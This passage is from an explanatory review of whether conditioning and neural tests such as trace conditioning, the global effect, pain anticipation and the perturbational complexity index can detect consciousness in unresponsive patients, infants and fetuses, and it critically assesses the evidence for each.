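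*Eye Movements Index Implicit Memory Expression in Fear Conditioning* uses a better method. Participants rated how strongly they expected the unpleasant event on each trial, so the researchers could work out when each person noticed the rule. Fifteen people noticed it, but four of them did so within six trials, which left too little data from before they were aware of it. The other 11 noticed it between trials 7 and 23. Anything they learned before then may be learning without awareness of the rule. But asking people what they expect on every trial encourages them to look for a rule.

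The test of awareness also has to be sensitive and cover whatever the person could have learned from. For example, a participant may have noticed that pictures with a dark left side come before a shock, but if the experimenter asks her only whether the snake or the wallaby was dangerous, she may truthfully say that she has no idea. For hidden stimuli, people should have to choose between alternatives even if they feel they are guessing. The check should also mix visible and hidden stimuli, as in Travers and colleagues' second experiment, because people who expect to see nothing may stop trying.

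Researchers should decide before collecting data whom they will exclude and why. Excluding someone who can't identify a clearly visible arrow is reasonable, because she may have misunderstood the instructions. Excluding people for seeing the hidden stimulus raises the problem of regression to the mean, so it is better to adjust the stimulus beforehand until the whole group performs at chance. The same task should also produce learning when the stimuli are visible. Otherwise, a failure to learn from hidden stimuli may only mean the task is too hard.

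Finally, when a study finds no significant learning, an ordinary significance test can't show whether there was none or the study was too small to detect it. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit learning and no learning. In Travers and colleagues' first experiment, the results for hidden arrows were 3.3 times more likely if people had not adapted to the block than if they had. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 77% confident that people had not adapted. In the second experiment, the factor was 21.6, which gives about 96% from the same starting odds. These figures depend on how much learning the researchers assumed would occur if people did learn, so researchers should also fix that assumption in advance.

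### Which parts of UAL have occurred without awareness

| Feature | In subjects presumed unconscious | With stimuli the learner does not perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Novel stimuli | Shown in decerebrate cats, with simple tones | Shown for fear of neutral pictures, if participants really did not see them |
| Compound stimuli | No evidence found | Suggested by fear of hidden wallabies, but a single feature might explain it |
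| Learning across a gap | Shown in decerebrate guinea pigs | Disputed: shown in monkeys with blindsight and some masking studies, but not with inaudible tones |
| Flexible revaluation | Slow reversal in decerebrate cats | Disputed: shown for fear, but not for the use of arrows |
| Learning new actions | Only changes to existing responses clearly shown | Disputed, and the instructions supplied the action |
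| Second-order conditioning | No evidence found | No evidence found |
| All of these together | No evidence found | No evidence found |

The results in the right-hand column come from people and monkeys who were awake and conscious of other things. Trace conditioning to hidden signals would therefore refute the 2020 prediction about stimuli, but it would not show that a bee with the same ability feels nothing. The guinea pigs are a more relevant comparison for the bee, if they really were unconscious.

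The most useful missing experiment is a test of second-order conditioning with hidden stimuli. Birch knew of no demonstration of this, and suggested that second-order conditioning might be a marker by itself. An experimenter could pair a hidden picture with a shock, then pair a second hidden picture with the first but never with the shock, and see whether people came to fear the second. If they did, it would be a serious problem for the marker, especially if the pictures were new compounds. A negative result would be harder to interpret. If fear of an unseen picture fades within a few trials, people may stop fearing the first picture before they can learn to fear the second, so the experimenter would have to check that they still feared the first when the second stage ended.

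## Using learning tests with unresponsive patients

Unlike volunteers in masking experiments, who can say what they saw, some people with severe brain injuries never answer anyone, though they open their eyes in the morning and close them at night. A learning test looks promising for these patients because it doesn't require them to understand a question or move on request, although a conscious patient may still fail it and an unconscious patient may pass.

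### Coma, the vegetative state and the minimally conscious state

A patient in a coma does not wake up or respond. A patient in the vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, sleeps and wakes and has a range of reflexes, but shows no awareness. A patient in the minimally conscious state sometimes shows signs of awareness. These definitions appear in *The efficacy and safety of low-intensity focused ultrasound pulses*, the protocol for a treatment trial.

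*Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* (Sangare, Munoz-Musat and colleagues, 2024) divides the minimally conscious state into two levels. Patients at the lower level ("minus") may follow a moving object with their eyes or move a hand towards a painful spot. Patients at the higher level ("plus") also show some sign of language, such as obeying an instruction. Patients have emerged from the minimally conscious state once they can communicate accurately or use objects properly.

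Doctors usually make the diagnosis with the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised. It has 23 items in six groups: hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. The items in each group range from reflexes to behaviour that needs some thought. In the vision group, for example, following a moving mirror scores higher than blinking at a sudden threat. Examiners repeat the test because a drowsy patient may fail to follow the mirror one day but follow it on another.

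A vegetative diagnosis therefore means nobody has seen a sign of awareness. Cortese, Riganello and colleagues (2020), in *The Trace Conditional Learning of the Noxious Stimulus in UWS Patients*, put the rate of misdiagnosis at around 30%. Sangare and colleagues say that up to 15–20% of patients who seem vegetative have brain activity that suggests a minimally conscious or even conscious state.

### A conditioning test at the bedside

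Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues published the best-known bedside learning test in 2009. *Sea Slugs, Subliminal Pictures, and Vegetative State Patients* (Bekinschtein, Peeters and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure. The patient hears a tone for 250 milliseconds and, after half a second of silence, feels a puff of air on the eye for 100 milliseconds. At other times she hears a different tone with no puff after it. According to Cortese and colleagues, there were 70 tones of each kind.

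Electrodes record muscle activity around her eye and can detect a twitch too weak to close the eyelid. The half second of silence matters because any response then comes before the puff. She counts as having learned the difference between the tones only if her muscle activity is higher after the warning tone than just before it, with no such rise after the control tone. Without the control tone, a patient made jumpy by the puffs could pass by tensing at every sound.

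The study included 22 patients, most in a vegetative or minimally conscious state, along with 16 healthy people and 12 people under general anaesthesia. Stern's *Can unresponsive brains learn?* reports that the healthy people learned, the anaesthetised people did not, and 15 of the patients showed a clear rise in muscle activity after the tone. Diagnosis was a poor predictor of who would learn. Scientific American's *Conditional Consciousness* reports that some vegetative patients learned better than some minimally conscious ones.

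Of the 13 vegetative patients in the study, two responded to the warning tone but not to the control tone, and another four responded to both. Two patients therefore learned by the stricter criterion, or six if responding to both tones counts. The stricter count is safer, because a patient who startles easily would respond to both tones without having learned anything. If the study's total of 15 learners used the looser criterion, all nine of the other patients must have learned, but that total may not be comparable with the count of six.

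Sangare and colleagues also report that the amount of learning correlated with cortical atrophy, the wasting away of the cortex. According to Scientific American, learning also predicted recovery over the next year with about 86% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many patients recovered. If 70% did, predicting recovery for every patient would have been 70% accurate.

The anaesthetised controls in the 2009 study were having an endoscopy under propofol. They did not learn to tense their eye muscles before the puff, which shows that tones and puffs alone do not produce this response. It does not show that the learning needs consciousness, because propofol may have blocked their memory as well as their consciousness. Testing people under a lighter dose, who can still answer questions but will remember nothing afterwards, would be more informative. If they also failed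 to learn, the drug's effect on memory might be enough to explain the 2009 result.

### Measuring sweat and heartbeats

A patient who cannot control her eyelids may still sweat when she expects pain. Cortese and colleagues tested 30 vegetative patients about a month after their injuries, along with 13 healthy people. They played two short low notes before a passage from Beethoven's Sixth Symphony. They played the same two notes and then a long high one before pressing firmly on a fingernail or toenail, with a gap of one second. After three rounds of pressure, the patients heard the warning notes without the pressure.

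To count as a learner, a patient had to sweat more at these last warning notes than in the last trial with music, but less than in the last trial with pressure. All 13 healthy people met this criterion, and so did nine of the 30 patients. If the three responses varied at random, one person in six would produce that order, which is a high false-positive rate for a test of a single patient. But all 13 healthy people would be very unlikely to pass by chance.

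The warning for pressure was also longer than the warning for music and ended on a high note, so it might have been more arousing from the start. The researchers could have checked this by playing the notes alone before training, but they did not. They found that the response shrank when the notes continued without any pressure. This would happen in people who had learned that the notes signalled pressure, but also in people who had only got used to a striking sound.

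The researchers also measured how irregular the patients' heartbeats were, using sample entropy. To calculate it, they found pairs of short runs of beats with similar timing, then checked whether each pair still matched when both runs were one beat longer. If a proportion *p* of the pairs still match, the entropy is −ln *p*. It is about 0.92 if 40% still match and about 1.39 if 25% do, so a higher value means a less predictable heartbeat. The learners had higher entropy than the other patients during training. A cut-off of 1.245 correctly classified patients and controls as learners or non-learners only about 72% of the time on data the researchers had not used to set it.

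They reported much higher accuracy, over 90%, for a rule based on how much people sweated at the final warning notes. But they had defined learning partly by the size of that response, so the high accuracy largely follows from the definition.

Eight of the nine learners entered the minimally conscious state within about four weeks, and none of the other 21 patients did. Learning predicted this change with a sensitivity of 100% (all eight patients who improved were learners) and a specificity of 95% (21 of the 22 who did not improve were non-learners). Two non-learners improved later, about six months after their injuries, which lowers the sensitivity to 80% (eight of the ten who eventually improved were learners).

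The cause of the injury does not seem to explain the result. Of the fifteen patients with traumatic injuries, such as from a blow to the head, six learned. All six improved within the four weeks, while none of the other nine improved. These are small numbers from one hospital, but they suggest that the learning test gave doctors information they didn't already have.

### Anticipating pain

Sangare and colleagues designed a simpler test that needs no equipment. The examiner touches the patient's middle finger for about two seconds, waits about a second, and then presses hard on the nail. If the patient pulls her hand away at the touch on any of three trials, she has anticipated the pain. If she doesn't, the examiner tries up to three more times without the wait.

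The researchers screened 61 patients and tested 57, after excluding three who did not move in response to pain and one who pulled away from any touch.

| Diagnosis | Patients | Anticipated across the gap | Anticipated with or without the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative state | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimally conscious, minus | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Minimally conscious, plus | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 5 | 5 | 5 |

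Anticipation of pain distinguished minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones with a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 96%. The comparison included 52 patients, so the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 81%. A patient who anticipates pain is therefore very unlikely to have a vegetative diagnosis, but many minimally conscious patients will not anticipate it. An existing scale that scores reactions to pain had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 79% in the same patients.

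Both figures measure agreement with the bedside diagnosis, which may be wrong. The vegetative patient who anticipated pain counts as an error by the test, although scalp recordings of electrical activity (EEG) suggested that his brain was expecting sounds. Sangare and colleagues think he was probably minimally conscious without showing it. If 15–20% of vegetative patients have more brain function than they show, that would be about four or five of these 24, so the test probably missed most of them.

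It's also unclear whether the patients who passed had learned anything. The test had no control touch that was never followed by pain, so a patient might have pulled away because the earlier presses had made her hand sensitive. For ethical reasons, the examiners also warned patients that they would be testing responses to unpleasant stimuli. A patient who understood the warning could have expected pain without learning from the pairings, and her response would then be evidence of understanding but not of conditioning. This may help explain why patients with signs of language did so well.

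The study also doesn't show that the gap matters. The examiners gave the version without a gap only to patients who had failed the version with one, so no patient could have passed with the gap and failed without it. Sangare and colleagues nevertheless count the absence of such patients in the test's favour. They suggest that learning anything in three trials may need higher mental abilities, with or without a gap.

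They describe anticipation as a sign that certain networks in the cortex are working, which does not necessarily mean that the patient is conscious. They also call for a larger replication to check whether different examiners get the same result and whether a patient who is tested again gets the same result.

### Conditioning in sleep, anaesthesia and coma

If sleeping or comatose people can learn to link two stimuli separated by a gap in time, a vegetative patient who does so need not be conscious. Anat Arzi and colleagues reported in 2012 that sleeping adults who heard tones followed by pleasant or unpleasant smells came to sniff differently at the tones alone. Sleep is an imperfect example of unconsciousness, though, because people dream and small areas of the brain can be active as if awake. Sangare and colleagues also cite a report of trace conditioning under anaesthesia, which conflicts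 with the 2009 result, though the drugs and doses may have differed.

Evidence of learning in coma is harder to explain away. Juan, Nguissi and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence of trace conditioning in comatose patients*, recorded EEG in 29 people in a coma after a cardiac arrest. An alarming sound usually followed one tone after 800 milliseconds of silence, but never followed another tone. They trained a computer program to distinguish brain activity during the alarming sound from activity during silence, then looked at trials in which the first tone played without the alarming sound. If a patient's brain expected the sound, its activity in the silence after the first tone should look more like its response to the sound than its activity after the other tone did.

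Eight of the 29 patients showed this effect early in the session. Five of the eight were undergoing cooling, which these hospitals combined with sedation, so they are unlikely to have been awake and merely unable to move. But only 4 of 12 healthy, awake people showed the effect. They had been told to ignore the sounds, which may have made them learn less. Whatever the reason, the absence of the effect cannot identify which patients are unconscious, because most of the conscious people tested didn't show it either.

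The statistics are also a reason for some caution. According to the paper, the researchers used a signed-rank test to compare each person's score with 200 scores from scrambled data. That test detects whether the scrambled scores tend to be lower than the real one, which is an easier standard to meet than requiring the real score to exceed nearly all of them. A lenient threshold would not by itself explain why the effect was weaker just before and just after the sound was due. Still, the effect was a brain response, not a learned action, so it may show only that the brain can predict a sound.

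### Three readings of a vegetative patient who learns

Suppose a vegetative patient reliably tenses her eye muscles at the warning tone but not at the control tone. One explanation is that she was misdiagnosed and is conscious but can't show it. Bekinschtein and colleagues take roughly this view. Like Clark and Squire, they think learning across a gap requires contingency awareness, so patients who learn must be at least partly conscious.

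The weak point in this argument is the step from findings in healthy people to conclusions about an injured brain. Sea slugs can also learn across a gap. Bekinschtein and colleagues reply that the same ability can depend on different mechanisms, just as insects, birds and bats evolved wings separately. Trace conditioning might then require consciousness in humans but not in slugs. But if there is more than one way to learn across a gap, an injured human brain might also use one that does not require consciousness.

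Joseph Giacino, a specialist in brain injury, raised this second explanation when the 2009 study appeared. The results in comatose patients give it some support, as does trace conditioning in decerebrate guinea pigs.

A third explanation is that part of the architecture has started to work again. The rehabilitation researcher John Whyte told Scientific American that a patient might plausibly have some circuits that work and others that don't. Brain scans that Sangare and colleagues discuss fit this idea. Patients with visual signs of the minimally conscious state had more activity in visual areas, and those with motor signs had more in areas that process bodily sensation, rather than all sharing one network. This explanation is about the patient's brain, so it doesn't compete directly with the other two. A patient whose architecture has partly recovered may or may not be having experiences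 yet.

To check whether a patient has been misdiagnosed, doctors should look for other signs of awareness on the same day as the learning test, including in brain scans taken while the patient is asked to imagine an action. Signs that appear later don't show whether the patient was conscious during the test. The eight patients in Cortese and colleagues' study who entered the minimally conscious state might have been conscious when they learned, or might have become conscious afterwards.

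Distraction could help to show how a patient is learning. In 2003, C. J. Han and colleagues found that flashing lights stopped mice from learning to link a tone with a shock when there was a time gap between the two, but not when there was no gap. A second task had the same effect on Clark and Squire's volunteers. If a patient still learned despite a distraction that stops healthy people from learning, she would probably be learning in a different way. If the distraction stopped her from learning, her learning would depend on attention as theirs does, which would be some evidence that she is conscious, but not proof.

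A more demanding test is whether a patient can learn that her action has an effect. Lancioni, Bosco and colleagues studied this kind of learning in *Assessing learning as a possible sign of consciousness in post-coma persons* (2014). They worked with seven patients who could make only very limited movements, and compared periods with and without stimulation. In such a test, a small switch might let a patient turn on music by moving a finger. Because music might make her move more anyway, the tester should include a period in which it plays regardless of what she does. If she then learned to use a second switch when the first stopped working, that would be some evidence of flexible learning, which is closer to unlimited associative learning (UAL) than an anticipatory blink is.

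If the patient is partially recovering, she should show an uneven set of abilities that grows over several weeks, so the tester would need to repeat the tests. If she had been conscious all along, she should show many abilities as soon as someone found a response she could make. Learning without consciousness is the hardest explanation to confirm, because another test might always detect a sign that the earlier ones missed. It becomes more likely if she keeps learning while a range of sensitive tests detects nothing else.

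### When the injury itself causes the failure

A patient can fail a learning test for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Eyeblink conditioning involves the prefrontal cortex as well as the cerebellum and hippocampus, according to Greer and Thompson's *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning in Psychiatric Conditions* (2017). Damage to any of these may impair it. *Effects of OEF/OIF-Related Physical and Emotional Co-Morbidities on Associative Learning* argues that the pattern of successes and failures across tasks can help show which structure is damaged.

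| Problem | What the tester sees | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing loss | No response to either tone | Record the brain's responses to sound, or use a touch as the signal |
| Damage to the nerves or muscles of the eyelid | No blink at the puff itself | Give the puff alone before training, then measure sweat or EEG instead |
| Damage to the cerebellum | A blink at the puff, but no learning with or without a gap | Test learning with a response other than blinking |
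| Damage to the hippocampus | Learning without a gap but not with one | Keep the time from the start of the tone to the puff the same in both tasks |
| Drowsiness or poor attention | Results that change from session to session | Repeat the test at different times of day |

Damage to the hippocampus is a particular concern after cardiac arrest because the hippocampus is very vulnerable to a lack of oxygen. Oxygen loss was the most common cause of injury among Sangare and colleagues' patients. Seven of the 21 patients injured this way anticipated pain, compared with seven of the ten with traumatic injuries, though the comparison across all causes found no significant difference. Some of the 21 may have failed the test because of poor memory, as people with amnesia can, and not because they lacked conscious experience.

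Learning with no gap between the tone and the puff would show that such a patient can hear the tone, feel the puff and blink, but not that she is conscious, since sleeping newborns can learn this too. To test her for consciousness, the tester needs evidence that does not depend on the hippocampus.

Cortese and colleagues first ruled out hearing problems by recording patients' brain responses to sounds. But the patients who did not learn also sweated less in response to the pressure itself. Their nerves may have carried the signal poorly, or their sweat response may have been weak, so they could have expected the pressure without showing it.

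Some healthy people fail as well. Bekinschtein and colleagues say that some of the more than 200 people in their own and Clark and Squire's data could report that the tone predicted the puff but never blinked before it came. These participants may have held their eyes open or relaxed while they waited. Bekinschtein and colleagues therefore say that we can't infer anything about a person's awareness from a failure to learn.

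### Predicting recovery and detecting consciousness

A test can predict recovery without detecting consciousness. When someone faints, a strong pulse is a good sign that she will soon wake up, but she is still unconscious when it is measured. Learning might likewise be a sign that enough of a patient's brain has survived for consciousness to return. Its correlation with cortical atrophy in the 2009 study fits this interpretation.

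A conscious patient may also never recover. In Sangare and colleagues' study, 26 of the 57 patients died within six months, including nine of the 28 who were minimally conscious. A patient who felt pain during the test and died a month later would count against the test as a predictor of recovery, even if it had correctly detected her experience. Among patients who had not yet emerged from the minimally conscious state, 47% of those who anticipated pain recovered consciousness by the researchers' criteria, compared with 27% of those who did not. A difference that large could easily arise by chance in a group this size, so the study neither establishes nor rules out a link between anticipating pain and recovery.

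Treatment decisions can also make a test look more accurate than it is. In the hospitals where Juan and colleagues worked, doctors discussed withdrawing intensive care within a week of the coma's onset if the signs were poor. If doctors counted a failed learning test among those signs, some patients who failed would die because their treatment stopped, and their deaths would make the test's prediction look correct. Researchers can prevent this by not showing the results to the doctors who decide on treatment. Bekinschtein told Scientific American that evidence of learning would be a clear argument for keeping a patient alive, but even if he is right, doctors should not treat a failure to learn as a reason to let a patient die.

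## Checking what neural tests measure: experience, learning or memory

Brain recordings are attractive for testing newborns and unresponsive patients because nobody has to blink, squeeze a hand or speak. But the person may still have to learn something to produce the response the test looks for. In Juan and colleagues' study, for example, comatose patients could show the expected EEG response only if their brains had learned which tone came before the alarming sound. Testers should therefore ask what someone has to learn, hold in mind or understand to pass each neural test.

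### The local-global test

Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Neural signature of the conscious processing of auditory regularities*, introduced a listening test that researchers now use with patients and infants. Faugeras, Rohaut and colleagues (2012), in *Event related potentials elicited by violations of auditory regularities in patients with impaired consciousness*, describe the version for patients. The listener hears short series of five sounds, with about a second and a half of silence between series. In some series all five sounds are the same (AAAAA), and in others the last one is different (AAAAB).

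The test combines two rules. The local rule applies within a single series, and a B after four As breaks it. The global rule depends on which series is common in the current block, and the rare series breaks it. Each block opens with 20 to 30 repetitions of one series, which then makes up 80% of the block, while the other makes up 20%. If AAAAA is the common series, AAAAB breaks both rules. If AAAAB is the common series, AAAAA breaks only the global rule, because nothing changes within it.

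The two kinds of surprise produce different brain responses. Strauss (2015), in *Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding during sleep*, describes an early response to an unexpected sound, the mismatch negativity, which comes from auditory areas after about 100 to 250 milliseconds. A later response, the P3b, begins at around 300 milliseconds and involves many connected areas. A break in the local rule produces the mismatch negativity even in people who are paying attention to something else. A break in the global rule produces the P3b, and researchers call this late response the global effect.

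The global effect requires learning. If 80 of 100 series are AAAAB and the rest are AAAAA, 80 of the 500 sounds are Bs, or 16%. A brain that only tracked how often it heard each sound would find B more surprising than A, so AAAAA would surprise it least. To be surprised by AAAAA, it has to store the usual series as a whole, keep it for about two seconds until the next one, and compare the two. Listeners can't know in advance which series will be usual, because it changes from block to block.

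*Auditory Event-Related "Global Effect" Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness* (Perez, Valente and colleagues, 2021) reports that healthy people who count the rare series all show the global effect. Among people given no instructions, only those who could report that there were rare series showed it. The others were awake and heard every sound but did not know the rule. This knowledge is much like contingency awareness in conditioning experiments.

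Bekinschtein and colleagues built the test on the assumption that keeping information active over time requires consciousness. If they are right, the global effect is evidence of consciousness, but its absence is weak evidence that a person is unconscious. Strauss, for example, found no global effect in adults in REM sleep, who may well have been dreaming but were not following the tones.

### The global effect in patients

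In the 2009 study, three of four minimally conscious patients showed the global effect, and none of four vegetative patients did. Perez and colleagues later tested 309 patients whose doctors could not tell whether they were conscious. The effect appeared in 15 of the 29 (52%) who had emerged from the minimally conscious state, but in 23% of minimally conscious patients and 23% of vegetative patients.

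So almost half of the patients who were clearly conscious on careful examination failed. Perez and colleagues explain that to pass, a conscious patient must also hear the sounds, attend to them, understand how the series are built, keep this in working memory and notice the rare series. Even if a patient had an independent 87% chance of managing each of these five steps, she would manage all of them only about half the time.

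The equal rates in the other two groups are harder to explain. If only conscious patients can show the effect, and 52% of them do so whatever their diagnosis, then about 45% of both the vegetative and the minimally conscious patients must have been conscious. For vegetative patients, that is far above the usual estimate of 15–20%. Perez and colleagues partly accept this, arguing that the behaviour doctors look for in minimally conscious patients shows that some cortical networks work, which is weaker evidence of consciousness than the name of the diagnosis suggests.

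Alternatively, some of the positive results may have been false. When a patient had several recordings, the researchers kept the first one that showed the effect, which made false positives more likely. A smaller study from 2023, *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities*, found the effect in 5 of 14 minimally conscious patients and none of 8 vegetative ones. This cleaner separation could be due to chance. If the true rate among vegetative patients were 23%, a group of eight would include no positives about 12% of the time.

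The global effect also predicted recovery to some extent. Among the survivors in Perez and colleagues' study, 80% of those who had shown the effect were conscious six months later, compared with 58% of the others. When the researchers left out patients who had already emerged from the minimally conscious state, the effect no longer reliably predicted recovery. In each group, 39% of patients died, so there is no sign that doctors withdrew treatment more often from patients who hadn't shown the effect.

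*Prognostication after cardiac arrest* reports that Tzovara and colleagues found the global effect in 10 of 24 people in a coma after cardiac arrest, including five sedated patients. This is a more serious challenge because, if the result holds up, a brain can learn the global rule without consciousness. The review suggests that the result may differ from earlier work because the team tested patients sooner, used different sounds or analysed the EEG differently.

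Poor memory could also make a conscious patient fail the test. Faugeras and colleagues warn that severe problems with working memory, or with forming new memories, can lead doctors to underestimate a patient's consciousness at the bedside. Their own test can mislead in the same way, because an amnesic patient might learn the rule, since she hears the common series again every couple of seconds, but forget halfway through the block that she was supposed to be counting.

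### Newborns and fetuses

The version for infants has four tones in each series and no counting task. *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of hierarchical rule learning in newborns* (Moser, Schleger and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of 20 babies between two and eight weeks old, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Each block started with 30 repetitions of one series, which took almost two minutes. The babies' brains responded clearly when the last tone in a series was different. The researchers found no global effect in the window they had planned to check, 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after the last tone.

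They then searched the rest of the recording and found a difference between 720 and 745 milliseconds. It was large in the five babies whose heart rate varied most, which suggests that they were awake or in active sleep, and absent in the five whose heart rate varied least. Perhaps a newborn must be fairly alert to learn the rule. But this explanation rests on five babies and a 25-millisecond window that the researchers chose after their planned analysis had failed. The result justifies repeating the experiment with babies who are clearly awake, but it is too weak to establish that newborns detect the global rule.

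The same group had played these sounds to 56 fetuses between 25 and 40 weeks of pregnancy and got usable brain recordings from 43 (Moser, Schleger and colleagues, 2021, *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth*). Across all ages, series that broke the global rule produced a larger response between 350 and 650 milliseconds after the last tone. When the researchers analysed the ages separately, the effect was significant from 35 weeks (p = 0.011) but not before then (p = 0.556).

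This does not show that the ability appears at 35 weeks, because the difference between the two age groups was not itself reliable (p = 0.14). Moser and colleagues chose the dividing line to get groups of similar size, and they say it does not mark the beginning of consciousness. They also describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The effect in the older fetuses came mainly from a weaker response to the common series that ended in a different tone. Learning the global rule should produce this weaker response, since a brain that expects the change should stop reacting to it. Repetition alone might also explain it, because the researchers analysed only common series that came just before a rare one, after the fetus had heard the same pattern at least twice in a row.

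Even a clear global effect in a newborn would be evidence of consciousness only if learning this kind of rule requires it. Newborns can learn some patterns in their sleep. Toth (2023) found that sleeping newborns' brains distinguished a regular sequence of tones from a random one after the pattern had repeated just once. The global rule is more demanding because it concerns whole series separated by silence, but nobody has shown how demanding a rule must be before a newborn needs consciousness to learn it. A newborn who fails the test may have been asleep, or may have heard every tone without storing the series.

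### Faces that infants can barely see

In 2013, Sid Kouider and colleagues reported a study that did not require infants to learn a rule. They showed faces to 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months for various lengths of time before a mask covered each face. In adults, the late brain response to such pictures stays small while people say they see nothing, then jumps at about the duration where they start to report seeing something.

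The infants' brains showed a similar jump. In five-month-olds, it was weak and began about 900 milliseconds after the face appeared. In the older infants, it began after about 750 milliseconds, whereas in adults it comes at around 300. An infant can produce this response to a new face, so a failure to learn during the session cannot explain its absence. If the response marks experience, it is a better test for infants than the global effect is.

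Infants can't report what they see, which weakens this evidence. The jump matters in adults because it coincides with their reports, and researchers have to assume that it means the same in infants. Moser and colleagues note that other researchers have interpreted similar slow waves in infants as a sign of turning attention to something new. Other experiments also suggest that masks don't hide pictures from five-month-olds. If so, it is unclear why their responses jump at all, though the studies used different pictures and masks.

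### Following an instruction without moving

Some patients can follow instructions in their imagination. Researchers ask the patient to imagine an activity, such as playing tennis, for about 30 seconds and then rest, and check whether activity in the relevant brain areas rises and falls to match. Faugeras and colleagues say that 5 of 54 patients in one early study managed this, and that one minimally conscious patient used it to answer a question with yes or no.

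Yelena Bodien and colleagues published a much larger study in 2024, with 353 people who had severe brain injuries. Of the 241 who did not follow instructions at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them according to fMRI, EEG or both. The other 112 did follow instructions at the bedside, so they serve as a check on the method. The recordings detected this ability in only 43 of them (38%) and missed it in the other 69.

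A pass is strong evidence of consciousness, because it is hard to see how a brain could repeatedly start and stop an arbitrary task on request without experiencing anything. The patient has to understand language, remember the instruction for half a minute and keep making the effort, but she doesn't have to learn a new association. Someone with amnesia could probably pass if the examiner repeated the instruction often enough. A patient who had lost language would fail, and so would every infant and animal.

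Answering questions takes more memory than following single instructions, because the patient has to remember which imagined action means yes and which means no. A patient might therefore follow single instructions but fail to communicate because she keeps forgetting what each action means.

### Whether the P3b reflects experience or what follows it

The global effect and many other late responses involve the P3b, which Birch and colleagues mention as a possible neural signature of experience. But someone who notices a rare series and counts it also recognises that it matters, adds one to her total and remembers the new total. Emanuel Donchin and Michael Coles proposed in 1988 that the P3b reflects this kind of updating in working memory. If so, a person who heard the series clearly but had no reason to do anything about it might not produce a P3b.

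No-report designs test this by showing people things they see but don't have to report. In 2020 Michael Cohen and colleagues used masks to make pictures of animals and objects visible or invisible. Visible pictures produced a large P3b when people had to say what they had seen, but none when they had nothing to report. If people still saw the pictures without having to report them, experience doesn't require a P3b.

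The difficulty with these designs is knowing whether people saw the pictures, because nobody asks them on the trials without reports. Cohen and colleagues inferred that people saw them because the pictures and masks were the same as on the trials with reports. Other researchers wait until the end of a block and ask people what they noticed. That works with healthy volunteers but not with amnesic patients, who might have seen everything and forgotten it by then. For these patients, a better method is to show a different moving pattern to each eye. People then see one pattern at a time, and small involuntary eye movements show which one, so they don't have to report or remember what they saw.

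Removing the report also doesn't stop people from thinking about what they see. Someone who notices a picture of a giraffe may keep thinking about it even when they don't have to report it, so a signal that remains in a no-report design could still come from that further thought.

Perez and colleagues note that both sides of the debate agree that a P3b requires conscious processing, even if it is not the signature of experience itself. A P3b would then remain a positive marker, as Birch and colleagues say of UAL. If other groups confirm the global effect in comatose patients, that would cast doubt even on the claim that a P3b requires conscious processing.

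### The perturbational complexity index

Measuring the perturbational complexity index (PCI) doesn't require the person to learn, pay attention or use language. A researcher holds a magnetic coil against the person's head and gives a brief pulse that activates a patch of cortex directly. EEG electrodes record how the activity spreads over the next few hundred milliseconds. A computer turns the recording into a grid with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. Each cell contains a 1 if the pulse caused significant activity at that place and moment, and a 0 if it didn't.

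The index measures how hard it is to compress this grid, much as a computer compresses a file. If the activity stays near the coil, the grid is nearly all zeros and compresses easily. It also compresses easily if the whole cortex responds in the same way, because one row then predicts the others. The index is high only when the activity spreads widely and differs from place to place. The formula is

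PCI = *c* × log₂*L* ÷ (*L* × *H*)

where *L* is the number of entries in the grid, *c* is the number of distinct patterns the computer needs to describe it, and *H* corrects for the proportion of ones and is 1 when half the entries are ones. For a grid of 10,000 entries, half of them ones, 300 patterns would give an index of about 0.40, and 150 would give about 0.20.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the cut-off in 2016, using 150 people whose state they could establish from what they reported. Some were awake, some were dreaming or under ketamine and described experiences afterwards, and some were in deep sleep or under other anaesthetics and described none when they woke. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. When the researchers then applied it to patients, it classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (95%) and 9 of 43 vegetative patients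 as conscious.

These figures are better than those of any other test here. The index requires no memory from the patient, but its cut-off depends partly on the memories of the people used to set it. Someone who had an experience under anaesthesia and forgot it before waking would have been counted as unconscious. The index might therefore be separating states in which people form memories from states in which they don't. Data from the awake volunteers can't rule this out, because they were both having experiences and able to form memories.

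If awake people with amnesia had an index as high as anyone else's, the index would not depend on the memory they have lost. The 2016 study included conscious people with brain injuries, some of whom may have had poor memories, but no published study seems to have selected people for amnesia and measured their index. The experiment would be fairly easy, because such patients can agree to take part, sit still and answer questions.

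Infants are harder to test. There are good reasons not to give healthy newborns magnetic pulses, and nobody could aim one at a fetus's cortex. In 2023, Joel Frohlich and colleagues proposed using sounds, flashes or smells instead and measuring the complexity of the brain's response. Unlike a magnetic pulse, these stimuli depend on working senses, so a deaf newborn would fail a test that used sounds.

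Early attempts to measure complexity have given mixed results. *Evaluating Complexity of Fetal MEG Signals* compared several measures, including the compression method behind the PCI. In fetuses, that method did not distinguish brain signals from control signals, and none of the measures changed with gestational age. Frohlich and colleagues reported in 2024 that the complexity of responses to tones fell as fetuses and newborns got older, and fell faster in male fetuses. Few people would interpret this as a loss of consciousness that is faster in males. In a developing brain, complexity probably also reflects how the cortex is maturing, so a cut-off derived from adults would be hard to interpret.

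The index also measures a person's overall state, so it can't show whether she experienced a particular tone. It is useful for deciding whether a newborn or a patient is conscious now, but it can't test UAL's central prediction, which is about individual stimuli.

### The comparison that is missing

The table gives the likely result of each test for an awake adult with severe amnesia. Most of the last column is prediction.

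| Test | What she must learn during the test | What she must hold in mind or understand | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global effect | Which series is common in the block | The usual series for about two seconds; the instruction to count for minutes | Uncertain |
| Late response to masked faces | Nothing | Nothing beyond attending to the face | Pass |
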